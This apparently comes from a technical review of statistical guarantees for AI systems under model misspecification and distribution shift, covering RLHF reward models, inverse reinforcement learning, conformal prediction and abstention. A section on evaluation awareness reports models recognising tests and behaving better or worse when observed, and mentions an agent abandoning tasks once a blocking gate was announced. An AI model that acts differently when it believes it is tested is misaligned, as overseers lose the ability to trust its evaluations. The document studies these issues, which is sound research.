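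A tempered posterior still requires a suitable sampling assumption, usually i.i.d. cases. At best it converges to the closest candidate, so no value of η would give the normal curve heavy tails. To get intervals with the right coverage, an analyst can choose η so that the posterior's spread matches the robust standard error, which gives η = 1/9 for the failure gaps. Good prediction may need a different value, and with several parameters a single η generally cannot correct every interval.

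### Comparisons between answers

Chatbot developers use statistical models of what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

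1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what this leaves out. People can find two answers equally good, their preferences can run in circles or depend on the available alternatives, and one number cannot keep safety and helpfulness apart.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. A million more comparisons would make the fit more precise but leave the prediction at 50%.

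Guarantees for RLHF often assume that the model of the data is correct. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), for example, proves that the average squared error in estimated reward differences falls in proportion to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. But the proof assumes that a true reward function generates the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers, two of each kind, in which the fitted reward favours the wrong kind by one reasonable measure. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the average log-odds that the first kind beats the second would equal the difference in their average rewards. Here the average log-odds favour the first kind, but the best-fitting reward favours the second. The preferences again form a cycle, and one pair, which the first kind wins 98% of the time, dominates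 the average log-odds. Overall, the first kind wins only 48% of the comparisons between kinds. The average log-odds and the overall win rate therefore favour different kinds, and more data would not settle which measure is right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that training a chatbot to maximise a misspecified reward can amplify the error.

For n answers, the Bradley-Terry model has one unknown number per answer, but without it each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs can have its own probability. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that any departure from Bradley-Terry, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed from the order of n log n to the order of n². For 1,000 answers, that is an increase from roughly 7,000 to a million, ignoring constants and other factors. This is a worst-case result in which an adversary chooses the departures.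 The required number also grows as the departure shrinks, which suggests that the comparisons are needed to learn the departure itself. According to the paper, RLHF can still be useful when the model is slightly wrong.

Developers can get an agnostic guarantee by testing the reward model on new comparisons. If it correctly predicts 65% of 10,000 randomly drawn comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 63.8% on its accuracy, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds. This bound applies to people's observable choices, but not to the goals behind them.

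### Goals behind behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a person's goals, expressed as a reward function, from a record of what they do. It needs a behavioural model that connects rewards to actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes three common ones. The first assumes that the person acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β sets how reliably they pick the best one. For a single choice between two answers with β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Real people are more complicated than any of these models.

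Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, show how a wrong model of the data leads to wrong conclusions. In their example, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant may conclude that the person wanted a walk.

They also simulated a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, so after six days a program that assumes noisy rationality gives a very high probability that Alice does not care about the task. When she finishes it, the program treats her behaviour as random, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, never gives a high probability that she does not care.

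A program can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they want. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a program that infers they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A program that infers roughly the right goal but makes small errors about how people pursue it could predict less accurately.

A more flexible behavioural model helped with Alice, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a model can be too flexible to identify what a person wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. If any planner is possible, any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the person's behaviour. Alice might be maximising a reward for doing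 exactly what she does, minimising the opposite reward, or acting the same way regardless of reward. Even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not distinguish these explanations. Whatever an assistant does on her behalf, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails, because the three odd explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives one that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would build in the answer. They conclude that the program needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. They take people's ability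 to understand one another as a sign that people share such assumptions. Asking Alice what she wants helps only if the program assumes something about how her answers relate to her goals.

Some errors in the behavioural model are harmless. Skalse and Abate call an error tolerable if, given unlimited data, the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one, for example because it ranks all courses of action in the same order. They prove that an error is tolerable exactly when the person's actual behaviour is what the model would predict for some equivalent reward. The proof assumes that the model identifies rewards up to equivalence when it is correct. If a program assumes β = 1 but the person acts with β = 2, for instance, it will infer twice the true reward, which ranks everything in the same order. Alice's procrastination leads the program to the wrong reward, because its model predicts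 the same behaviour from someone who does not care about the task.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also found that a behavioural model that is only very slightly wrong can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

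## Why can a system that passed its tests fail in use?

Bounds such as Hoeffding's hold without a correct model of the data, but only for the distribution the test data came from. Testing a chatbot on October's prompts therefore does not, by itself, bound its failure rate in November.

Kaur argues that a claim about deployment always needs a further assumption connecting the distribution of test inputs to the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose a system fails on every input in some set A and on no others. If A makes up one in a million test inputs and 99% of real ones, the system will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 cases and then fail 99% of the time in use. The test results would look the same if A were just as rare in use, so they alone can't show how often the system will fail in deployment.

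### Assumptions that connect tests to use

One such assumption limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Write Q for the test distribution and P for the deployment distribution. Then

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Drawing a prompt on which the chatbot fails is one of these events, so

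failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + TV(P, Q).

With a failure rate of 2% in tests and a distance of 0.05, the failure rate in use can be as high as 7%. This happens if 5% of the test prompts, all of which the chatbot handled well, are replaced by prompts on which it always fails. Sampling error raises the bound further. If the tester knows only that the failure rate in tests is below 5.9% with 95% confidence, the bound for use is 10.9%.

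Nobody knows the distance between the distributions of test prompts and real prompts, and samples often cannot reveal it. Suppose test prompts come evenly from a trillion possible prompts, and real prompts come evenly from a random half of them. The distance is then 0.5. But 1,000 prompts from each distribution would almost certainly contain no repeats, so they would not show that half of the possible prompts never occur in use.

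Total variation also gives a weak bound on rare failures. At a distance of 0.05, a system that fails once in a million test cases could still fail 5% of the time in use. An assumption about ratios gives a tighter bound for rare failures. If no kind of prompt is more than twice as common in use as in tests, the failure rate can at most double, from 2% to 4% or from one in a million to one in 500,000. However, this assumption doesn't hold if users send any kind of prompt that the test distribution lacks.

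Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that a developer can partly estimate. It compares the distributions only on events that matter for a chosen class of yes-or-no classifiers. For every classifier h in the class,

e_P(h) ≤ e_Q(h) + D + λ.

- e_P(h) and e_Q(h) are the error rates of h in use and in tests.
- D is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagree in use and how often they disagree in tests.
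- λ is the lowest total, e_P(g) + e_Q(g), that any single classifier g in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in use, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_P(h) is at most e_P(g) plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate is at most D higher than in tests. In tests they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most e_Q(h) + e_Q(g) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

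A developer can estimate D from inputs alone, provided the class is not too rich. But λ depends on the right answers in use, and a developer who had a random sample of those could measure the failure rate directly. λ can be 1 even when D is zero. This happens if the inputs stay exactly the same but every right answer flips, which makes a previously perfect classifier wrong every time.

### Changes in inputs, labels and answers

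*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays fixed. Three matter most here.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The right answer to each input | Schoolchildren start using a chatbot that the company tested on adults' prompts |
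| Target shift | How common each right answer is | What the cases with a given right answer look like | A disease is rarer at a new hospital, but those who have it show the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The right answer to a given input | Possibly everything else | After an election, a question about who is prime minister has a new answer |

Under pure target shift, only the mix of groups changes, and the error rate within each group stays the same. A model that misdiagnoses 2% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones has an overall error rate of 5% at a clinic where 62.5% of patients are sick, but 8.1% at a hospital where 23.7% are sick. The model's probabilities also become inaccurate. If it correctly gives a patient at the clinic an 80% chance of disease, the correct figure for an identical patient at the hospital is about 43%.

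Those two rates of disease come from Eniolade's *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five models on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and built conformal sets meant to contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. On other patients from the same records, every model ranked all the sick patients above all the healthy ones, and the sets contained the right diagnosis for 80% to 98% of patients. When Eniolade applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, that share fell to between 21% and 25%.

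The difference in how common the disease was cannot explain most of this. One model, a random forest, missed the right diagnosis for only 2 of 61 Indian patients. Even if both of those patients were healthy, reweighting the sick and healthy groups to match Boston would leave the model's coverage at about 93%, but its actual coverage there was 21%. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 measurements that the models used, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian patients. Eniolade also had to decide which Boston patients had the disease by applying a cutoff to a blood-test estimate of kidney function. Another model, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient exactly one diagnosis and had a coverage of 23.7%, which is what it would get by declaring everyone sick.

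Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test, not a formal validation. With so few patients and so many missing measurements, it shows little about how well a carefully adapted model would do. A hospital would probably notice that a third of the inputs were missing, but it would not have learned of the problem from the Indian test results, which were close to perfect.

### Changes around the model

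A language model's answer depends on the question, the surrounding text and the model's settings. A guarantee can fail when the surrounding text or the settings change.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied systems in which language models read one another's answers. They calibrated conformal sets for four small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked the models the same questions again, adding an invented conversation in which six other participants all chose the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the participants disagreed, or agreed on the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

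Coverage fell much further on some questions than on others. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities to make a combined system. In the tenth of questions for which the right answer had only just qualified for the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the average over all questions was 76%. They describe 76% as reassuring to an operator, but that seems too favorable given the 90% target. A narrower attack is harder to notice. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can ask the system questions, find the tenth on which it is least confident, and plant wrong answers only there. Coverage in that tenth fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

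This matters for systems that use the size of the set to decide whether to ask a person for help. One published design acts alone when its set contains a single answer. The planted answers turned the combined system's first choice from right to wrong on some questions. For 12% of those questions, the set contained only the wrong answer, so a system with that design would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model that Hu and Su tried, the figure was 71%.

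Hu and Su argue that the inputs did not change in these experiments, because the questions were the same. But if the invented conversation counts as part of the input, this is an extreme covariate shift, since no calibration case included one. On either reading, the calibration scores and the new scores are not exchangeable, and whoever states the guarantee has to include everything that reaches the model in the description of the population.

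A coverage guarantee also depends on calibrating the system under the settings it will run with. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the numerical precision of the calculations and the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more peaked. Operators often lower the precision to save memory. The audit covered eight small models, four tasks and twelve combinations of settings. In one test on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the models ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90% when they had been calibrated under the same combination, but when they had been calibrated under one of the other eleven, it was 64% on average and 51% at worst.

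Changing a model's temperature after calibration can remove the right answer from its prediction set. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 produced a rule to include every answer with a probability of at least 15%. The model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and one of the 20% answers is right, so the set contains it. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 82%, 9% and 9%. The set now excludes the right answer, although the model ranks the answers as before.

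The direction of the error is hard to predict. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the same kind of mismatch caused severe undercoverage for some models and tasks, and coverage above the target for others. An operator who can list every combination in advance can calibrate under each one and use the most cautious threshold. This preserves 90% coverage under all of them but makes the sets larger.

A mismatch between test and use can also make a system look worse than it is. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two AI agents in relay, with the second continuing in the computer workspace that the first had left behind. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when tested from a clean workspace, but in 11.5% of runs in the actual relay. When tests started from copies of the workspace saved at the handover, the rate was about 11.9%.

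### How test prompts differ from real ones

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection. The comparison used two measures of text similarity, one based on shared words and one on a neural network's representation of meaning. Test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to others in the same set, depending on the measure, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Using both test sets does not help much, because they were about as different from each other as from the real queries.

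These figures show a difference but do not bound its effect, because an average similarity cannot be converted into a total variation distance. The real queries also represent ordinary use. A set of attacks should differ from ordinary use, and it may still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing test sets.

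A developer with access to real traffic can avoid much of the difference between tests and use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the replacements as a forecast for the new model's release, then compared it with the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The least accurate forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

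Most of that error came from technical differences between the replay system and the real product, not from a change in what users wrote. The researchers separated the two effects by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

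So in ordinary chat, these rates seem to change by a modest factor as use changes over a few months. This is useful evidence for an assumption about ratios, but past shifts don't limit how large the next one could be. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who reach the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts depend on the traffic they sampled, and warn against relying on the forecasts when a model gains a substantially new ability.

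### Predictions that change the population

The system itself causes some shifts. Suppose a bank forecasts the share of borrowers who will default and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so a forecast of p leads to an actual default rate of, say, 4% + 0.6p. If the bank forecasts 4%, then 6.4% of borrowers default. If it updates its forecast to 6.4%, then 7.8% default. Each forecast matches the default rate in the bank's latest data but is too low for the borrowers whose interest it determines.

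*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this kind of feedback. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model θ. The average loss of θ on D(θ) is what matters in use, but a test before release measures the loss of θ on D(θ′), where θ′ is the older model that was running when the test data arose. Even a very large test estimates only the loss on D(θ′).

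Repeated retraining may close the gap. In the example, the forecasts climb towards 10%, where the forecast matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the population moves when the model changes by a given amount, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For squared error the threshold is 1, and the borrowers' response of 0.6 is below it. If each extra percentage point in the forecast added more than one percentage point to the default rate, the forecasts would keep climbing.

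A stable model doesn't always have the lowest error. At the stable forecast of 10%, the bank's average squared error per borrower is 0.09. If the bank forecast no defaults, interest would fall, only 4% of borrowers would default, and the error would drop to 0.04, even though the forecast would be false. A guarantee of low error therefore doesn't show whether a system predicts well or makes its population easier to predict.

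Chatbots have the same problem in a milder form. A chatbot that gets better at medical questions will probably attract more of them, and each reply influences what the user writes next. Williams and colleagues keep the older model's side of the conversation and replace only the final reply, so their method misses the influence of replies on later messages. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

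### Models that recognise tests

A language model can sometimes detect that a prompt is a test. If it therefore fails less often on tests than in real use, test cases and real uses are not exchangeable, because the possible orderings of successes and failures are not equally probable.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test cases as tests, but also mistakes 5% of real uses for tests. It fails on 1% of the cases it takes for tests and on 20% of the others. Its failure rate is then about 1.2% in tests and 19% in use. This is a covariate shift, since the model can react only to differences between test inputs and real ones. In an ordinary shift, it would be bad luck if the new inputs were exactly those the system handles badly. This shift is especially damaging because the model fails more often on inputs it does not take for tests, and these are rare in testing but common in use.

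It is easy to show that a model can recognize tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The classification rates measure what a model can detect when asked. Unprompted comments about being tested are much less common. They appeared in 27% of GPT-5.2's runs in one group of alignment tests and in 0.018% of its real conversations.

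A model's internal activations may also differ between tests and real use, even when its output doesn't mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use these activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025). When researchers suppressed the internal activations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, though it still did at least as well as earlier models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more salient, without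 any intention to deceive. The motive doesn't matter for a statistical guarantee, because the test result is too optimistic either way.

By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. The two findings are compatible, since what a model says about a test can differ from what its activations register. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the ability to detect tests, points out that this ability can also make behavior worse, since a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions will have no consequences.

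OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra, while the two did about equally well on most alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), concludes from the similar scores that developers are losing ground. His conclusion follows if recognizing a test raises a model's scores, which is plausible, but the increase in signs of awareness does not establish that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already stated that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

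Replaying real conversations helps because it removes most of the differences that a model could react to. Where some remain, Zhao and colleagues work out what the tests still show. They call any sign that could tell an agent whether it is in a test a cue. Suppose the tester records the cue in every case and knows how common each cue is in use. Let c be the sum, over the cues that occurred in testing, of each cue's probability in use multiplied by the failure rate that the tests found for it. Let u be the total probability, in use, of cues that never occurred in testing. The failure rate in use then lies in the interval

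[c, c + u],

and the tests cannot narrow it further, because the agent might always fail or never fail when it meets an unfamiliar cue.

Suppose 5% of real uses look like exam questions, on which the agent failed 1% of the time in tests, and 85% look like casual requests, on which it failed 3% of the time. The other 10% involve a user's real files, which no test included. Then c is 0.05 × 1% + 0.85 × 3%, or 2.6%, and the failure rate in use is between 2.6% and 12.6%, ignoring sampling error in the two measured rates. A million more exam questions would not shrink the interval, but a modest number of tests with realistic files would. If no cue from real use appears in testing, the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

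The result requires that the agent's behaviour depend only on the recorded cue and chance. A capable model may respond to cues that the tester did not record, and the true rate can then lie outside the interval. Even a cue that the operator adds deliberately can make a forecast wrong. Zhao and colleagues used logs of an agent's earlier work to predict the effect of a gate, a program that blocks risky commands. The agent's behaviour was consistent with the prediction when they installed the gate without telling it. When they announced the gate in its instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 tasks, more than predicted.

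## Which guarantees hold when inputs keep changing?

If inputs can change in any way, no test before deployment can guarantee a limit on the failure rate in use. A guarantee for changing inputs therefore needs further information or action from the operator. The operator may know how the inputs have changed, or have grounds to assume a limit on how far they can change. Without either, the operator can adjust the system after each mistake, let it decline unfamiliar inputs, or check random samples of its work after deployment.

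### Reweighting past cases

A skin clinic calibrates its conformal sets on 1,000 past patients, of whom 10 were children. It then opens a children's ward, and half its new patients are children. If the model is worse at diagnosing children, coverage will fall below the 90% target.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore coverage under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes. The clinic weights each case by its input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in calibration. Here a child has a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50, and an adult 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. To set its threshold, the clinic adds up weights instead of counting cases, going up the sorted scores until it reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which the clinic assigns to an infinitely high score.

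Ordinary conformal prediction treats every case as equally likely to be the new one, whereas this proof uses unequal probabilities. If we pool the old cases with the new one, without recording which is new, the probability of getting this pool with a particular case as the new one is the probability of drawing the whole pool from the old population, multiplied by that case's weight. Each case's probability of being the new one is therefore its share of the total weight. This makes the new score a weighted random draw from all the scores, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.

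Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift towards some kinds of section. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and the weighted version covered 90.8%. They knew the true weights because they had created the shift. In practice, an operator can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and using its predicted odds that an input is new. This requires inputs from deployment but not their right answers, and it gave 91.0% coverage in the same experiment. One type of classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same strategy for target shift, with weights that depend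 on the right answer instead of the input.

Unequal weights waste data. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the clinic this is about 40, because the 10 children hold half of the total weight. The coverage that the clinic gets from its own calibration set therefore has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points instead of one. If the clinic had only 99 past patients, one of them a child, each new child's own weight would be a third of the total. The past patients would hold only two thirds of the weight, which is less than the required 90%, so every child's set would list every diagnosis. Such a set satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help a doctor.

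Bounds based on the largest weight can exaggerate the loss. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) considers a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of cases to about 1%, which gives its members a weight of about 21. Some bounds would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although the shift barely affects the other 99% of new cases. The rule of thumb divides the sample size by only 1.2. Pournaderi proves a bound on the coverage of the threshold actually in use. When the acceptable miss rate is 5%, the bound's main term depends on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the highest weights, which is 5.2 in this example.

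Reweighting needs every kind of new input to occur in the calibration population, since no weight can make up for a missing group. It also needs accurate weights. Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès showing that errors in the weights can lower coverage by as much as half their average size. A sample of inputs cannot show whether the right answers for those inputs have changed.

### Limits on the size of the change

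If the weights are unknown, a guarantee can rest instead on the assumption that the shift is small. A distributionally robust bound covers every deployment distribution within a chosen distance of the test distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) builds conformal sets of this kind by raising the threshold. If the distance is total variation, the calculation is the same one that bounded the chatbot's failure rate in use. A shift of at most r can lower coverage by at most r, so the clinic should aim for 90% plus r. A formula in *When Environments Shift* (2026) implies the same target. If r is 0.05, a clinic with 99 past cases uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If r is 0.1, it has to aim for 100% and list every diagnosis for every patient.

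The choice of distance can matter as much as the size of the limit. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the test distribution, of the squared difference between a case's weight and 1. If it is at most c, coverage of β can fall as far as

β − √(cβ(1 − β)).

Pournaderi's growing subgroup produces a total variation distance of 0.01 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.2. Ignoring sampling error, a developer who knew only the total variation distance could guarantee 90% coverage by aiming for 91%. A developer who knew only the chi-squared divergence would have to aim for 97.3%, because a divergence of 0.2 is also consistent with shifts that reduce coverage much more.

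Divergences based on weights cannot describe inputs that never occurred in calibration. If the clinic buys a new camera that makes every photograph slightly brighter, none of its new images will have occurred in calibration, even though the change may be harmless. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, therefore allow both a small movement of every input and a complete change in a limited share of cases. If the small movements can raise a score by at most s, and the share of complete changes is at most r, the clinic finds the threshold for coverage of 90% plus r, then adds s to that threshold.

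All these guarantees depend on a limit that cannot be determined from the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible limit, and describe their method as well motivated but "still heuristic". They also cite evidence against setting the limit too low. Error rates rose by 50% to 100% when other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures.

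For gradual change, an operator can limit the drift from one case to the next. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for cases that they trust more. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after the new case and past case i swap places. Then

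loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The proof swaps the new case with a past case picked at random according to the weights. If no swap changed the distribution, the weighted ranks would give the usual coverage. Each swap that does change it changes the probability of a miss by at most dᵢ. The same bound holds with distances between sequences of scores, which are often much smaller because changes that don't affect the model's errors don't increase them.

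A natural choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage falls by at most 2 points. At 0.001 per case, the limit is 20 points. After a sudden change, coverage can be up to 37 points lower under the bound once 100 new cases have arrived, and up to 5 points lower after 300. Reducing the weights faster helps with both kinds of change but leaves less data. With a factor of 0.9, the new case always has more than a tenth of the total weight, so a 90% set has to include every answer. Barber and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where all past weights are zero, no coverage is lost but the set contains everything.

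On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases at a 90% target, and weighting recent cases more heavily raised this to 89.0%. Unlike estimated covariate-shift weights, fixed weights also preserve the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable. But an operator can rarely measure the distances needed to calculate how much coverage is at risk. Barber and colleagues suggest that qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that drift is gradual, may still be enough to choose sensible weights.

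### Correction after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume nothing about how the inputs change. Instead, their method needs the right answer soon after each prediction. The operator keeps a working miss level aₜ, which takes the place of the target α when setting the threshold at step t. Let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 if it contains it. The level for the next step is

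aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T steps with M misses in total, the level has moved from a₁ to

a₁ + γ(αT − M).

It cannot move far. If the level is below 0, the set includes every answer, so it cannot miss and the level goes back up. If the level is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level comes back down. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Rearranging gives

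|M/T − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 0.1, the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target over the first 1,000 steps and within 0.91 points over the first 10,000. Most of this margin is below the target, where errors are harmless. Because the level starts close to 0, the number of misses can never exceed the target by more than 11, so the miss rate over the first 1,000 steps lies between 0.9% and 11.1%.

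This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even if an adversary picks every input. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move. With a fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, varying about as much as it would by chance alone.

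But a much simpler rule also meets the target. It lists every possible answer nine times in a row, then lists none, and repeats. Exactly 10% of its sets miss the correct answer, whatever the data, and it needs no model. In a clinic, nine of every ten patients would get a list of every possible diagnosis, and the tenth would get an empty list. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a rule of this kind as a baseline, the "Trivial Predictor", and calls its sets practically useless.

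Long-run coverage also doesn't limit when the misses happen. If a clinic sees equally many patients each day, prediction sets that always contain the right diagnosis on weekdays but only 65% of the time at weekends still average 90% coverage. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore judge a method by how far its coverage is from the target at each step, given the data so far. They get strong results by detecting drift and discarding old calibration data, but these results require independent cases, and the bounds are good only if changes are rare or slow. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee, but recommends it when an unknown shift can be arbitrarily large.

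Enforcing the average too strictly can make individual sets worse. Over a million i.i.d. cases, perfect 90% sets would produce 100,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method in the example never allows more than 11 excess misses. It can only achieve this by making sets too large after bad luck and too small after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* how strict the rule can be before this matters. They require the miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size has β = 1. They show that for β up to 1/2, a method can meet the requirement and still do about as well on i.i.d. data as split conformal prediction. The total error in step-by-step coverage then grows in proportion to √T. For stricter requirements, it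 has to grow at least as fast as T^β. The dividing line is at 1/2 because chance alone moves an average by about 1/√T.

The method suits share prices, where the true price is known the next day. It suits medical diagnosis less well, because a biopsy can take weeks and doctors order one only for some patients. Chatbots pose a similar problem, since most users never report whether a reply was right.

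### Permission to decline

A system that may decline to answer can have a low error rate even on inputs that nobody anticipated. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, named after the symbols for the training and deployment distributions. The learner gets labeled training examples and a batch of unlabeled inputs from deployment. It must answer few of the new inputs wrongly and rarely decline inputs like those in the training data.

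A simplified version shows how both are possible. It has N yes-or-no classifiers, one of which is always right, before and after the shift.

1. Pick a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the n training cases.
2. Look for another classifier that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on more than 5% of the batch, not counting inputs already declined. If there is one, decline every input on which the two disagree, and look again.
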